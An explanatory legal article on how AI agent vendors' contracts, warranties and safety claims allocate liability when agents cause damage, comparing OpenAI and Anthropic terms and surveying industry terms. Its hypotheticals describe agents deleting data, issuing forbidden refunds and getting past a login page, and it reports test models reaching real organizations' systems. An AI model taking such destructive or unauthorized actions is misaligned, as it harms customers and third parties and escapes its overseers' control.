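# What AI agent vendors' safety promises are legally worth when agents cause damage

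## What does a vendor promise when it sells an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems. It can run code, move files, place orders, issue refunds and send messages, often without anyone approving each step. The company that sells access to the agent (the vendor) has a contract with the business or person who uses it (the customer), and that contract determines most of what the vendor owes if the agent causes damage. These contracts are mostly adapted from agreements for cloud software, where the main concern was that the service would stop working, but an agent can do a great deal of harm while the service is running as the vendor said it would.

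### What is new about an agent

A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. An agent acts without waiting for that decision. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) identify three features that agents add to the language models they are built on. The user sets a goal, but the agent works out the means and revises them as new information comes in. It can call on tools and other AI systems. It also acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. A customer can therefore know exactly what it asked for and still not foresee what the agent will do.

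The agent does all this with permissions the customer has granted. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes a support agent that checks an account, resets the password and writes to the account holder. It needs standing access to the account system and to email to do this. If it resets the wrong password, the account system cannot easily distinguish the mistake from a legitimate instruction, because the agent's credentials are valid.

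Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how often people review an agent's actions before they happen. It covers Claude Code, a coding agent Anthropic sells, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (around 9% of turns, against 5%), so they were still watching, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act.

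Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through its interface for programmers. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a Claude model classified the actions and the data cover only Anthropic's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and a contract about damage has to address the rare action that causes harm.

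### Who has a contract with whom

An AI agent often runs on a model trained by a company other than the vendor, called the model developer. Sometimes the vendor is also the model developer, as Anthropic is for Claude Code. When they are separate, the vendor has contracts with both the model developer and the customer, but the customer may well have none with the model developer. A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with the vendor, such as a shopper, a job applicant or a company whose server the agent has damaged. More companies can be involved, and Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* also lists data providers and hosting companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the EU AI Act's names for the main roles as model provider, system provider and deployer.

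Reed and colleagues observe that developers in this chain know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know how they will use them but may not know about the weaknesses.

Model developers frequently disclaim liability for the accuracy of what their models produce, according to Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, and vendors may pass those limits on to their own customers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the company between developer and customer as the "squeezed middle", because it must pay the difference if it accepts more liability to its customer than the model developer accepts towards it. Vendors may not expect their terms to protect them completely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes an agent developer's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even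 where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

### The parts of the contract

Many agent projects run on standard software contracts with a few terms about agents "merely bolted on", as another law firm, Bristows, puts it in *Spotlight on Agentic AI*. Coding tools also carry over terms from earlier software. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers and found that they consistently made users responsible for the output. Treude considers that coherent when a person supervises closely, but much less clearly so when the agent works alone.

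Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement* is a convenient example of the parent form. It is a free template that a committee of dozens of lawyers drafted for both buyers and sellers. The quotes in the table below come from it unless a cell names another source.

| Part | What it does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Service level agreement (SLA) | Promises measurable performance, usually the share of time the service is available | "Target Uptime", followed by a percentage |
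| Service credit | Gives the customer a discount on fees when the vendor misses a service level | A percentage "of the monthly Cloud Service Fee" |
| Exclusive remedy | Makes one remedy the only one the customer may claim for a given failure | "as its only remedy" |
| Warranty | Promises something about what the product is or does; a breach gives a claim for damages | Bristows: "in accordance with good industry practice" |
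| Disclaimer | Removes warranties that the law would otherwise imply | Clifford Chance: "as is" |
| Exclusion of consequential loss | Bars claims for loss that follows indirectly from a breach, such as lost business | Clifford Chance: "consequential, incidental, indirect, special or punitive damages" |
| Liability cap | Sets the most a party can owe under the contract | A multiple of "Fees paid or payable by Customer to Provider in the 12 month period" before the claim |
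| Carve-out | Makes an exception to a cap or exclusion | Breach "resulting from gross negligence or willful misconduct" |
| Indemnity | Promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party | Claims that the service "infringes upon anyone else’s intellectual property" |
| Arbitration clause | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Any dispute goes to final and binding arbitration |

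### How a customer's claim meets them

Suppose a retailer gives an agent access to its order database and refund system. Overnight, the agent deletes two years of order history and refunds several hundred shoppers who hadn't requested refunds. The retailer wants the vendor to pay. Its lawyer would work through the contract roughly in the order below, and the claim can fail at almost any step.

The SLA does little to help the retailer show that the agent's conduct broke a promise the vendor made. The version of Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement* with a full SLA sets targets only for uptime and for how quickly the vendor responds to support requests. The service was up all night, so the retailer has no service credit to claim.

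That leaves warranties. In English law, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a term to the contract requiring the vendor to use reasonable care and skill, though vendors often substitute an express promise to follow good industry practice. Bristows points out that both standards concern how the vendor develops and runs the agent. A vendor that tested properly may therefore have kept its promise even though the agent wiped the database. Vendors will not usually guarantee the agent's conduct itself. If this vendor did breach the standard, the retailer must still prove that the breach caused the deletion, which is hard with a system that may not behave the same way twice.

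American law gives buyers more protection, at least when they buy goods. *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* (Fortnow and Kim) sets out the rules in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in large part. A seller's factual statements about a product can become express warranties. The law also implies a warranty that the goods suit their ordinary purpose. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's skill, the law implies a warranty that the goods suit that purpose too. An agent that the customer reaches over the internet looks more like a service than like goods, which would put it outside Article 2, though courts have sometimes applied the article by analogy.

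A vendor that made a promise may also have disclaimed it. Under Article 2, a seller can disclaim the implied warranties with words such as "as is" if a reasonable person would have noticed them. Express warranties are harder to disclaim. But many contracts contain a merger clause, which declares the written document to be the entire agreement, and Fortnow and Kim explain that this clause and a no-warranty clause can together exclude a spoken assurance. A retailer may therefore be unable to rely on a salesperson's statement that the agent would never delete anything.

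Even if a promise survives, the contract may fix what the customer gets when the vendor breaks it. Under Common Paper's simpler service commitment, if the vendor falls short two months in a row, the customer's only remedy is to end the order and recover prepaid fees for the unused period. But an exclusive remedy for downtime should not stop the retailer from suing over a deleted database, if it can find a promise that the deletion broke.

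Recovery also depends on the kind of loss. Clifford Chance lists lost profits, regulatory fines, business disruption, reputational damage and lost data among the losses a defective agent is likely to cause. Standard terms tend to exclude most of these, either by name or as indirect loss. The retailer's best chance is probably to recover the refunds, which were paid directly from its account. Its claim for the sales it lost while staff rebuilt the order history is much more doubtful.

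Any remaining liability is subject to the cap, which Bristows says is usually 100% of annual fees or something similar. Terms for trial customers can be worse. Common Paper's sample wording for a pilot removes the vendor's warranties and indemnity and sets the cap at $1,000. Customers with bargaining power often push for a higher cap, but it helps them only if they can first show a breach.

A carve-out may remove the liability cap for certain claims or replace it with a higher one, known as a supercap. Hallden's *Increased and Unlimited Claims (optional)*, Common Paper's guide to this part of its template, lists privacy, security, confidentiality, gross negligence and willful misconduct as the typical subjects. Gross negligence is conduct far below the ordinary standard of care, though the exact test varies by jurisdiction. The template's pre-ticked options put breaches of privacy, security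 and confidentiality under a supercap and leave only indemnities unlimited. The parties can also select gross negligence, but it counts only if it led to one of those breaches. None of the options plainly covers an agent that misuses access it was entitled to have, so the parties would need to write that in themselves.

The unlimited indemnity can also work against the customer. In the template's suggested wording, the vendor indemnifies the customer only against claims over intellectual property and similar rights. The customer indemnifies the vendor against claims that result from breaking the restrictions on use, one of which forbids using the product to get unauthorized access to anyone else's network. If an agent broke into another company's system while pursuing a goal the customer had set, the vendor could argue that the customer owed it an uncapped indemnity. The customer would answer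 that it never "used" the product that way, and the template does not resolve the question.

Under an arbitration clause, an arbitrator decides these questions instead of a court. The clause often comes with a class-action waiver, which prevents customers with small losses from combining their claims in one case.

### Contract and tort

All of this depends on agreement, whereas a tort is a civil wrong that needs no contract. The law imposes the duty on everyone in a certain position, and the person harmed can sue for its breach. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body backed by the Ministry of Justice, published Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how English law treats accidental harm from AI. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026),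 companies in the chain allocate risk mainly through contract, and negligence is the likely main route where no contractual remedy exists.

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The defendant must be a person or a company. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable. Whether it can be an "agent" in the legal sense, with power to bind someone else, is a separate question.

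A customer who accepts a liability cap agrees, in effect, not to claim more than a certain sum. A shopper who never dealt with the vendor is not a party to that agreement, so the vendor cannot use the cap against the shopper, and the shopper generally cannot sue on the vendor's warranties. Laytons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability* notes that English legislation allows a contract to extend its benefits to outsiders, but the contract has to be drafted to do so.

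The customer usually cannot avoid the cap by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. Law Insider's *Common use of General Cap Clause in Contracts*, from a database of contract language, includes a version that limits all liability "arising out of or related to this Agreement", which is broad enough to cover a tort claim between the two parties.

This can leave the customer paying damages in full but recovering only part of the money from the vendor. Suppose the retailer's agent also sends one shopper's address and order history to a stranger. If the shopper has a good claim against the retailer, the vendor's contract does not cap it. But that contract does govern what the retailer can recover from the vendor. Clifford Chance warns that the standard indemnity does not typically cover an agent's actions and that the terms often exclude third-party claims outright.

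## What do vendors' contracts say about an agent's actions?

OpenAI and Anthropic train models, sell agents that run on them, and publish their standard terms. Those terms mostly make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Each company promises little about how its agent will behave and limits what it would pay for breaking a promise. But a few words in a definition can determine whether the customer has a claim at all.

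### OpenAI's clause on agents

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on what the company calls "dots" and related features that act for the user. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The user must also oversee them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes. If the agent can spend money, the user is responsible for the transactions and must monitor the accounts and take any errors to the bank or payment provider, and the section offers no refund from OpenAI.

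These terms apply to businesses as well as consumers, and they prevail over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict.

The words "on your behalf" leave some room for argument. Suppose the retailer in the earlier example, whose agent refunded several hundred shoppers overnight, had told the agent not to issue refunds without approval. The retailer could argue that refunds made against its instructions were not made on its behalf. OpenAI would reply that the retailer chose the agent's access and had a duty to set appropriate limits, and that a block in the refund system would have stopped the refunds even though the instruction didn't. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. But the clause doesn't distinguish between actions the user asked for and actions the user had forbidden, so an arbitrator would have to decide whether it covers both.

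It is also unclear how much oversight is enough. Users who turn on automatic approval, as experienced Claude Code users often do, can review actions only afterwards. OpenAI's terms do not make clear whether a review after the damage counts.

Agents often work through other companies' services. OpenAI calls these connections apps and covers them in a separate section, giving the example of asking for a reservation on a restaurant's website. The user is "solely responsible" for actions taken through apps and uses them at their own risk. OpenAI warns users in capitals not to enable an app unless they trust the underlying service and have reviewed its terms. The one-sentence section on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers only the open-source and other licenses that may apply to generated code. If Codex deleted a customer's files, the relevant terms would be in the general clause on agents, assuming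 Codex is one of the "related" features it covers.

### What OpenAI promises businesses

Business customers also accept OpenAI's Services Agreement. The version discussed here took effect on May 31, 2025, and OpenAI replaced it on January 1, 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the automated tracker ConductAtlas, quotes the same exclusion of indirect loss from the newer version and reports the same twelve-month cap, so the main limits seem to still apply.

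OpenAI's only performance warranty is that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". It supplies everything else "as is". A customer whose system was damaged therefore has to find a statement in the documentation that the agent's conduct contradicted. The customer has a good argument for breach if the documentation states that the agent asks before deleting files and the agent deleted them without asking. A statement that the agent can delete files may not be enough, because an agent that deletes the wrong ones may still conform to it.

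The warranty also applies only if the customer uses the services in accordance with the agreement, which includes a duty to oversee agents. Under this wording, OpenAI could argue that a customer who failed to review the agent's actions has lost the warranty. That would be harsh, particularly if review would not have prevented the damage.

OpenAI also disclaims all liability for "Customer Content", which includes the model's output as well as the customer's input. It is unclear whether an agent's action counts as output. A command to delete a folder is text that the model generated, so it looks like output, but the loss of the folder is a consequence of running the command. If an arbitrator treated both as output, OpenAI might owe nothing for the deletion, whatever the size of the liability cap, unless the customer could rely on the documentation warranty.

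The cap is the amount the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event. It does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's unpaid fees. A separate clause excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, with different exceptions. For example, if OpenAI fails to follow its security measures, the customer can claim lost profits, but only up to the cap.

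The exception for gross negligence may help the customer less than it appears to, because it refers to "a party's" gross negligence and the agent is not a party. The customer would need to show that OpenAI itself was extremely careless, perhaps by proving that it released a version of the agent it knew would ignore limits on deletion.

OpenAI accepts "no liability" for experimental features, meaning anything it identifies as alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation, "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement". Read literally, this overrides even the exception for gross negligence. The *Service terms* add that OpenAI does not promise that content in a beta service will be secure or will not be lost or damaged. So whether a new agent feature is labelled a preview can matter more to a customer than the amount of the liability cap.

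Each side also gives the other an indemnity. OpenAI's covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The *Service terms* extend it to output, with a list of exceptions, for customers who use OpenAI's programming interface or the Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The customer's indemnity covers claims related to use that breaks the agreement, to applications the customer builds on OpenAI's models, and to Customer Content. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the contract, contain almost the same warranty and cap, but the customer's indemnity there covered input but not output. The 2025 agreement added output. If an agent writes and sends a damaging email, OpenAI could argue that any resulting claim against it "relates to" output and that the customer must cover the claim without limit.

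Shops that send OpenAI their product listings have a separate contract, the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which caps OpenAI's total liability to them at $1,000.

### Anthropic's two sets of terms

The main text of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use, has no clause on an agent's actions, but it incorporates further terms for particular services. It defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate, "before using or sharing" them.

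This wording suits a chatbot better than an agent that runs its own commands. Anthropic could instead rely on a sentence that makes the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". But the contract's next sentence covers compromised accounts and malicious attacks, so a customer could argue that the provision is about who gets into the account, not what Anthropic's own software does there.

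Anthropic makes no promise about performance comparable to OpenAI's promise about documentation. It warrants that it is authorized to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It provides the services and outputs "as is" and "as available". The retailer would therefore have no warranty to sue on in the main text and would probably have to allege negligence, and the limits on liability expressly apply to negligence claims.

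Anthropic's limits are also stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. Both companies cap liability at twelve months' fees, but Anthropic's terms make an exception only for indemnities, so the cap applies even to gross negligence, as far as the law allows.

Anthropic also names lost data in its exclusion, which covers "consequential, incidental, special, indirect, or exemplary damages, including" lost profits, revenue, data and other items. A customer could argue that "including" makes these items examples of indirect loss. On that reading, the customer could still recover the cost of restoring a database the agent deleted, up to the cap, because that cost is a direct loss. Anthropic would argue that it listed data to exclude such claims. A single arbitrator would decide, in Dublin for customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and in San Francisco for everyone else.

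Anthropic asks customers for a narrower indemnity than OpenAI does. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's usage policy, service-specific terms or restrictions, but not outputs as such. In return, Anthropic indemnifies the customer against claims that their paid, permitted use violates intellectual property rights.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions", and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also acknowledges that actions may contain errors or fail to "operate as you intended", and agrees not to rely on them without independent confirmation.

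The user also warrants that directing Claude to take actions will not violate any applicable law. That is a lot to promise when the agent chooses how to reach the user's goal. A person who asks an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website may not know that it will try to get past a login page.

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for every kind of damages, including direct loss. They also cap liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months, which presumably matters only if the law does not allow the complete exclusion. Users must indemnify Anthropic against losses related to their use of the service or to the service's actions, whether or not they broke the terms. That section of the terms does not require Anthropic to indemnify users.

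A business can end up on consumer terms by accident. Anthropic states that its commercial terms do not cover the use of Claude Pro, an individual subscription, by "individuals or entities". An employee who connects a personal subscription to a work system may therefore expose the employer's data to an agent governed by consumer terms. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, similarly warns that staff use of individual accounts can affect the company's contractual rights.

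The table compares the three sets of standard terms. The first column combines the 2025 Services Agreement with the November 2026 *Service terms*.

| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The customer, who must also oversee the agent | No express clause in the main text; the customer answers for activity under its account | The user, for "all Actions" |
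| Warranty about performance | Services match the documentation in all material respects | None | None |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The greater of $100 and 6 months' payments |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities, customer's fees | Indemnities | None, except where the law requires |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None in the liability section |
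| Customer's indemnity | Use in breach of the agreement, customer's applications, inputs and outputs | Inputs, and uses that break policies or restrictions | Any use of the service or its actions, among other things |
| Beta features | No liability at all | No separate rule in the main text | No separate rule in the liability section |

### How common these terms are

The largest survey, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), suggests that the limits are close to universal, at least in contracts that customers accept online. It examined 86 tools, starting from a venture capital firm's list of the fifty most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any disagreements.

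Of the 86 tools, 84 (97.7%) had terms excluding or limiting warranties, and 83 (96.5%) had terms excluding whole categories of damages, such as consequential or punitive damages. Terms that purport to void negligence claims appeared in 73 (84.9%), and terms that fixed or capped the damages a user could recover appeared in 72 (83.7%).

The 84.9% figure for negligence includes both outright denials of liability and softer wording about users assuming the risk. Newman and Sawicki counted, for example, a sentence in Claude's terms that places use of the service at the user's own risk. A court might well enforce an outright denial but read the softer wording as falling short of a waiver. The figure therefore measures how often vendors try to exclude liability for negligence, but is little guide to how often they would succeed.

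The most common cap on damages, used by 41 tools, combined a fixed sum with the amount the user had paid. Adobe Firefly, an image generator, capped damages at the greater of $100 and three months' payments. Another 24 tools limited damages to whatever the user had paid, which for a free user is nothing. Seven used only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500. Newman and Sawicki group all of these under "liquidated damages", a term that usually means a sum the parties agree in advance will be owed for a breach. The examples they quote only limit how much a user can recover, and the user would still have to prove a loss.

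Indemnities mostly protect the vendors. Users had to indemnify the vendor under 75 of the 86 sets of terms, and in 60 of those, merely using the service could trigger the obligation. Only ten expressly mentioned the AI's output as a trigger. Only two vendors promised to indemnify users against claims that output infringed copyright.

These results cover generative AI tools in general, including many that only make images or text, and count a small image editor as much as ChatGPT. Newman and Sawicki did not record who was responsible for an agent's actions. The terms have also changed since the study. The sentence it quotes from Claude's terms put "the services and materials" at the user's risk, and Anthropic's October 2025 version adds "actions", which extends the disclaimer to agents.

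Two European studies cover fewer contracts. Birhane (2026) and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab read the terms of six services from the position of an EU consumer: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. They report that none promised any particular quality of service, and that all disclaimed warranties about matters such as performance and defects. Some of the documents they read are fairly old for this purpose, such as Google's general terms from May 2024.

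All six services gave consumers 30 days' notice of new terms, whereas 47 of the 86 tools in the American survey could change their terms without meaningful notice. But the six services could change how they worked without notice, so an agent could start behaving differently while keeping the permissions the user granted to the old version.

*Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed 20 standard consumer and business contracts from 13 American, European and Chinese providers of chat services, as they apply to customers in the UK and Europe. Marks & Clerk, summarizing the research, says that consumer and business terms can differ dramatically and that "most caps are tiny". The gap between Anthropic's two contracts fits this finding, although a cap of twelve months' fees could still be large for a company that spends millions on an agent.

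The trade publication Reworked reports that every major provider's business terms disclaim warranties about the accuracy of output and exclude consequential losses, and that liability is typically capped at twelve months' fees. It adds that Microsoft's terms make users responsible for how they use Copilot's outputs. This is journalism and not a systematic count, but it agrees with the contracts above.

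### What large customers negotiate

None of these surveys covers the terms that large customers, such as banks and airlines, negotiate with vendors. Newman and Sawicki left out enterprise products such as IBM Watson because private documents usually govern them alongside any public terms. They also left out cloud platforms from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Large customers may have much better protection than the published terms suggest, but their negotiated contracts are mostly confidential.

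One partial exception is the version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for US government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes. It removes compulsory arbitration and the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. Its liability cap does not apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by negligence, and OpenAI cannot materially change the agreement unless both sides sign the change. But it keeps the documentation warranty, the twelve-month cap for ordinary losses and the refusal of liability for beta features.

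In place of the indemnity, the agency warrants that its inputs and outputs will not give rise to any third-party claims against OpenAI. If an agent's output did lead to such a claim, OpenAI could allege breach of that warranty, so removing the indemnity helps the agency less than it first appears. The cap should at least limit what the agency owes, which it would not have done under the indemnity.

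This contract is weak evidence of what a private customer could negotiate, because the parties changed standard terms that conflicted with government procurement law. It does show that a private customer might try to make its own changes in the order form, which ranks above both the service-specific terms and the main agreement. The customer could use the order form to replace the clause on agents with a different division of responsibility.

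OpenAI has written a more precise oversight rule for some government customers. The rule is in an addendum for its service under FedRAMP, the US government's security authorization program for cloud products. Agencies that generate code through the service's programming interface must have a person review the code before it goes into production. An agency can tell in advance whether it is complying with this rule, which is much harder with a duty to provide "appropriate" oversight.

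## Do safety claims made outside the contract bind the vendor?

Vendors promise much more about safety outside their contracts than in them. They advertise agents as safe, publish documentation on how the agents behave, and release system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks. The largest model developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most severe risks. A customer whose agent has deleted a database may well find a claim in this material that turned out to be wrong. Whether the customer can sue over it depends mostly on how specific the claim is and where the vendor made it.

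### How a statement becomes a warranty

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American test for goods, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing the buyer a sample. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. But the statement must become "part of the basis of the bargain", and mere opinion or praise, which lawyers call puffery, does not count.

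Courts usually treat a statement as puffery if it is too vague to prove false, but the results are hard to predict. In *Keith v. Buchanan* (1985), a California appeal court held that brochures describing a sailboat as seaworthy had created an express warranty, even though "seaworthy" is a fairly general word for a safe boat. A customer could cite that case against a vendor that called its agent safe. The vendor would answer that there is no settled standard for a safe agent, as there broadly is among sailors for a seaworthy boat.

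States disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the statement. In *Weinstat v. Dentsply* (2010), a California court held that dentists suing over a statement in the directions packed with an ultrasonic cleaning tool they had bought did not need to prove reliance. A customer who first read an agent's documentation after subscribing could make a similar argument.

Even a specific statement may not bind the vendor. If a court treats the agent as a service rather than goods, the customer may have to show that the statement was a term of the contract. The source of the statement also matters, because section 2-313 covers what the seller tells the buyer. If the vendor built its agent on another company's model, the system card comes from the model developer, so the customer would have to show that the vendor repeated or adopted the claim.

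### Three sample sentences

Suppose the retailer in the earlier example, whose agent deleted two years of order history, had read one of these sentences before it bought the agent:

1. "Our agent puts safety first."
2. "The agent asks for approval before it deletes a file."
3. "In our tests, the agent deleted a file without approval in 0.4% of runs."

The first is almost certainly puffery. It describes the vendor's priorities, and the retailer could not prove it false by pointing to one deletion.

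The second is a statement of fact about what the product does, so a court applying section 2-313 would probably treat it as an express warranty. If the agent deleted the order history without asking, the statement was wrong. The claim would be much weaker if the wording were "The agent is designed to ask for approval," because that describes the design and may be true of an agent that sometimes fails to ask.

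The third is also a statement of fact, but about a test. It would be false if the vendor never ran the test or got a worse result. If the figure is accurate, one unapproved deletion does not contradict it, because a customer with 10,000 similar runs should expect about 40. The retailer would have to prove that its rate was higher than the published one. If it found unapproved deletions in 12 of 1,000 runs, where the published rate implies four, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about once in a thousand times. The vendor could still reply that the retailer's tasks were harder than the test tasks, and that it had never promised the same rate outside the test.

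So of the two factual sentences, the third gives the customer the weaker claim, even though it tells them the most about the risk. It may even help the vendor, which can argue that the retailer knew the agent sometimes deleted files without approval and gave it access anyway. System cards contain many such sentences.

### What a merger clause removes

A merger clause can prevent the customer from using even the second sentence. For goods, section 2-202 of the Code bars both parties from using earlier statements to contradict or add to a written contract that they meant to be complete and final. A merger clause is strong evidence that they meant this.

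Without a merger clause, an express warranty survives under section 2-316 if a court cannot reasonably reconcile it with a disclaimer. But that protection is subject to section 2-202. Under that section, a merger clause keeps the advertisement out of the contract, so there is no express warranty for the disclaimer to conflict with. A consumer might persuade a court that nobody intended a page of standard terms to be the whole agreement, but a business with lawyers would find that much harder.

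The merger clause in OpenAI's 2025 Services Agreement replaces all "prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings, whether written or oral". On its face, this means that advertisements, sales presentations and emails from the sales team are not part of the contract. The clause does bring in the order form and a defined list of policies (the service-specific terms, the usage policies, and the sharing and publication policy), but that list does not include OpenAI's safety framework.

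A customer would struggle to sue on a safety framework even without the merger clause. A framework mostly describes how the developer will test its models and guard against extreme risks. If the developer skipped one of those tests, the retailer would still have to show that the test would have prevented the deletion of its order history.

### What counts as "Documentation"

OpenAI's warranty that its services will conform to the "Documentation" is the main way a published statement could bind OpenAI despite the merger clause, because the warranty is itself part of the contract. The agreement defines Documentation as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". This definition is circular, since it doesn't explain what counts as documentation, but it is also broad, since it isn't limited to technical manuals or a list of web addresses.

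A help page that explains when an agent asks for approval is very likely covered. A safety guide for developers that describes how a particular safeguard works is probably covered too. A marketing page is also public, but few people would call it documentation.

It is less clear whether a system card counts as "Documentation" under OpenAI's agreement. The customer can argue that it does, because OpenAI publishes the card, the card documents the model, and OpenAI could have excluded it from the definition but didn't. Under California law, courts also read an unclear term against the party that drafted it if other methods of interpretation fail. OpenAI would reply that software contracts normally use "documentation" to mean instructions and specifications. The agreement somewhat supports that reading, because it refers elsewhere to usage limits "described in the applicable Order Form or Documentation",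 which suggests a manual more than a research report.

OpenAI probably has the better argument about system cards, but this may matter less than it seems because most of a system card reports past tests, like the third sample sentence. If the card reports that a safeguard failed in some tests, a service whose safeguard fails again still conforms to it. To show that the service doesn't conform, the customer needs a passage that describes how the product works now, such as a statement that the agent always stops for confirmation before a payment.

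If the retailer finds such a passage and the safeguard failed, it must still show that the service did not conform "in all material respects". OpenAI could point out that the agent had asked for approval thousands of times and failed to do so once. The retailer would answer that a safeguard against irreversible deletion is of little use unless it works every time, so one failure is material. That seems right where the documentation makes an unqualified statement, but less convincing where the same page warns that the agent can make mistakes, as a careful vendor's page would.

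If OpenAI breached this warranty, the retailer could claim damages, subject to the agreement's exclusions and liability cap, because the agreement does not make repair or a refund the only remedy. The retailer could also end the contract if OpenAI failed to cure a material breach within thirty days of written notice.

The retailer also has to prove what the documentation contained. The warranty runs throughout the term, and the definition of documentation is not limited to the version that was public when the customer signed, so OpenAI could change what it warrants by editing a page. A customer that depends on a documented safeguard should keep dated copies of the page or, better, ask OpenAI to copy the sentence describing the safeguard into the order form.

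### When a false statement is a tort

A customer that cannot sue for breach of warranty may still be able to sue for misrepresentation, which is a tort. To prove fraud under California law, the customer must show that the vendor misstated a fact, knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and intended the customer to rely on it. The customer must also show that it reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Negligent misrepresentation does not require proof that the vendor knew or was reckless, only that it had no reasonable grounds for believing what it said.

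A merger clause offers much less protection against a fraud claim. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed borrowers to offer evidence of spoken assurances that contradicted their written loan agreement. California's Civil Code also prevents a party from using a contract to exempt itself from liability for its own fraud.

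The difficulty is usually proving what the vendor knew. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations during Anthropic's security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records. If a vendor in this position had told a customer in June that its test agents could not reach the internet, the statement would have been false, but it would have been fraudulent only if somebody at the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would depend on whether the company should have checked its records sooner.

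A business that read a warning that the agent could delete files by mistake will also find it hard to argue that it reasonably relied on an advertisement without that warning. Forecasts are usually not statements of fact, so a claim like "this agent will never let you down" would fail for that reason as well as for being vague.

American courts often refuse to let a customer sue in tort over a broken contract when its only loss is financial. California makes an exception for some deliberate lies. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a parts supplier had falsely certified that its clutches met the required specification, and the state's Supreme Court let the buyer sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. It is less clear whether a customer with a purely financial loss could also sue for negligent misrepresentation.

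### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act on a false safety claim without relying on the contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect that person's decision about a product. The FTC is not a party to the customer's contract, so a merger clause does not bind it.

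Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Brinsa suggests that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" could become testable claims when a vendor uses them in a presentation to a business buyer. The second sample sentence would be easy to challenge if the vendor had never checked whether it was true.

The FTC has used this power against several sellers of AI products. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing, the detector was about 53% accurate on nonacademic text, according to Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases*. The proposed order required Workado to notify its customers. Companies that sell to other businesses can also face FTC action, according to the same article. Also in 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that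 its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards, and the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software for automated phone conversations, over its claims about earnings and refunds. These cases concerned performance and money, not damage done by an agent, but the legal test is the same.

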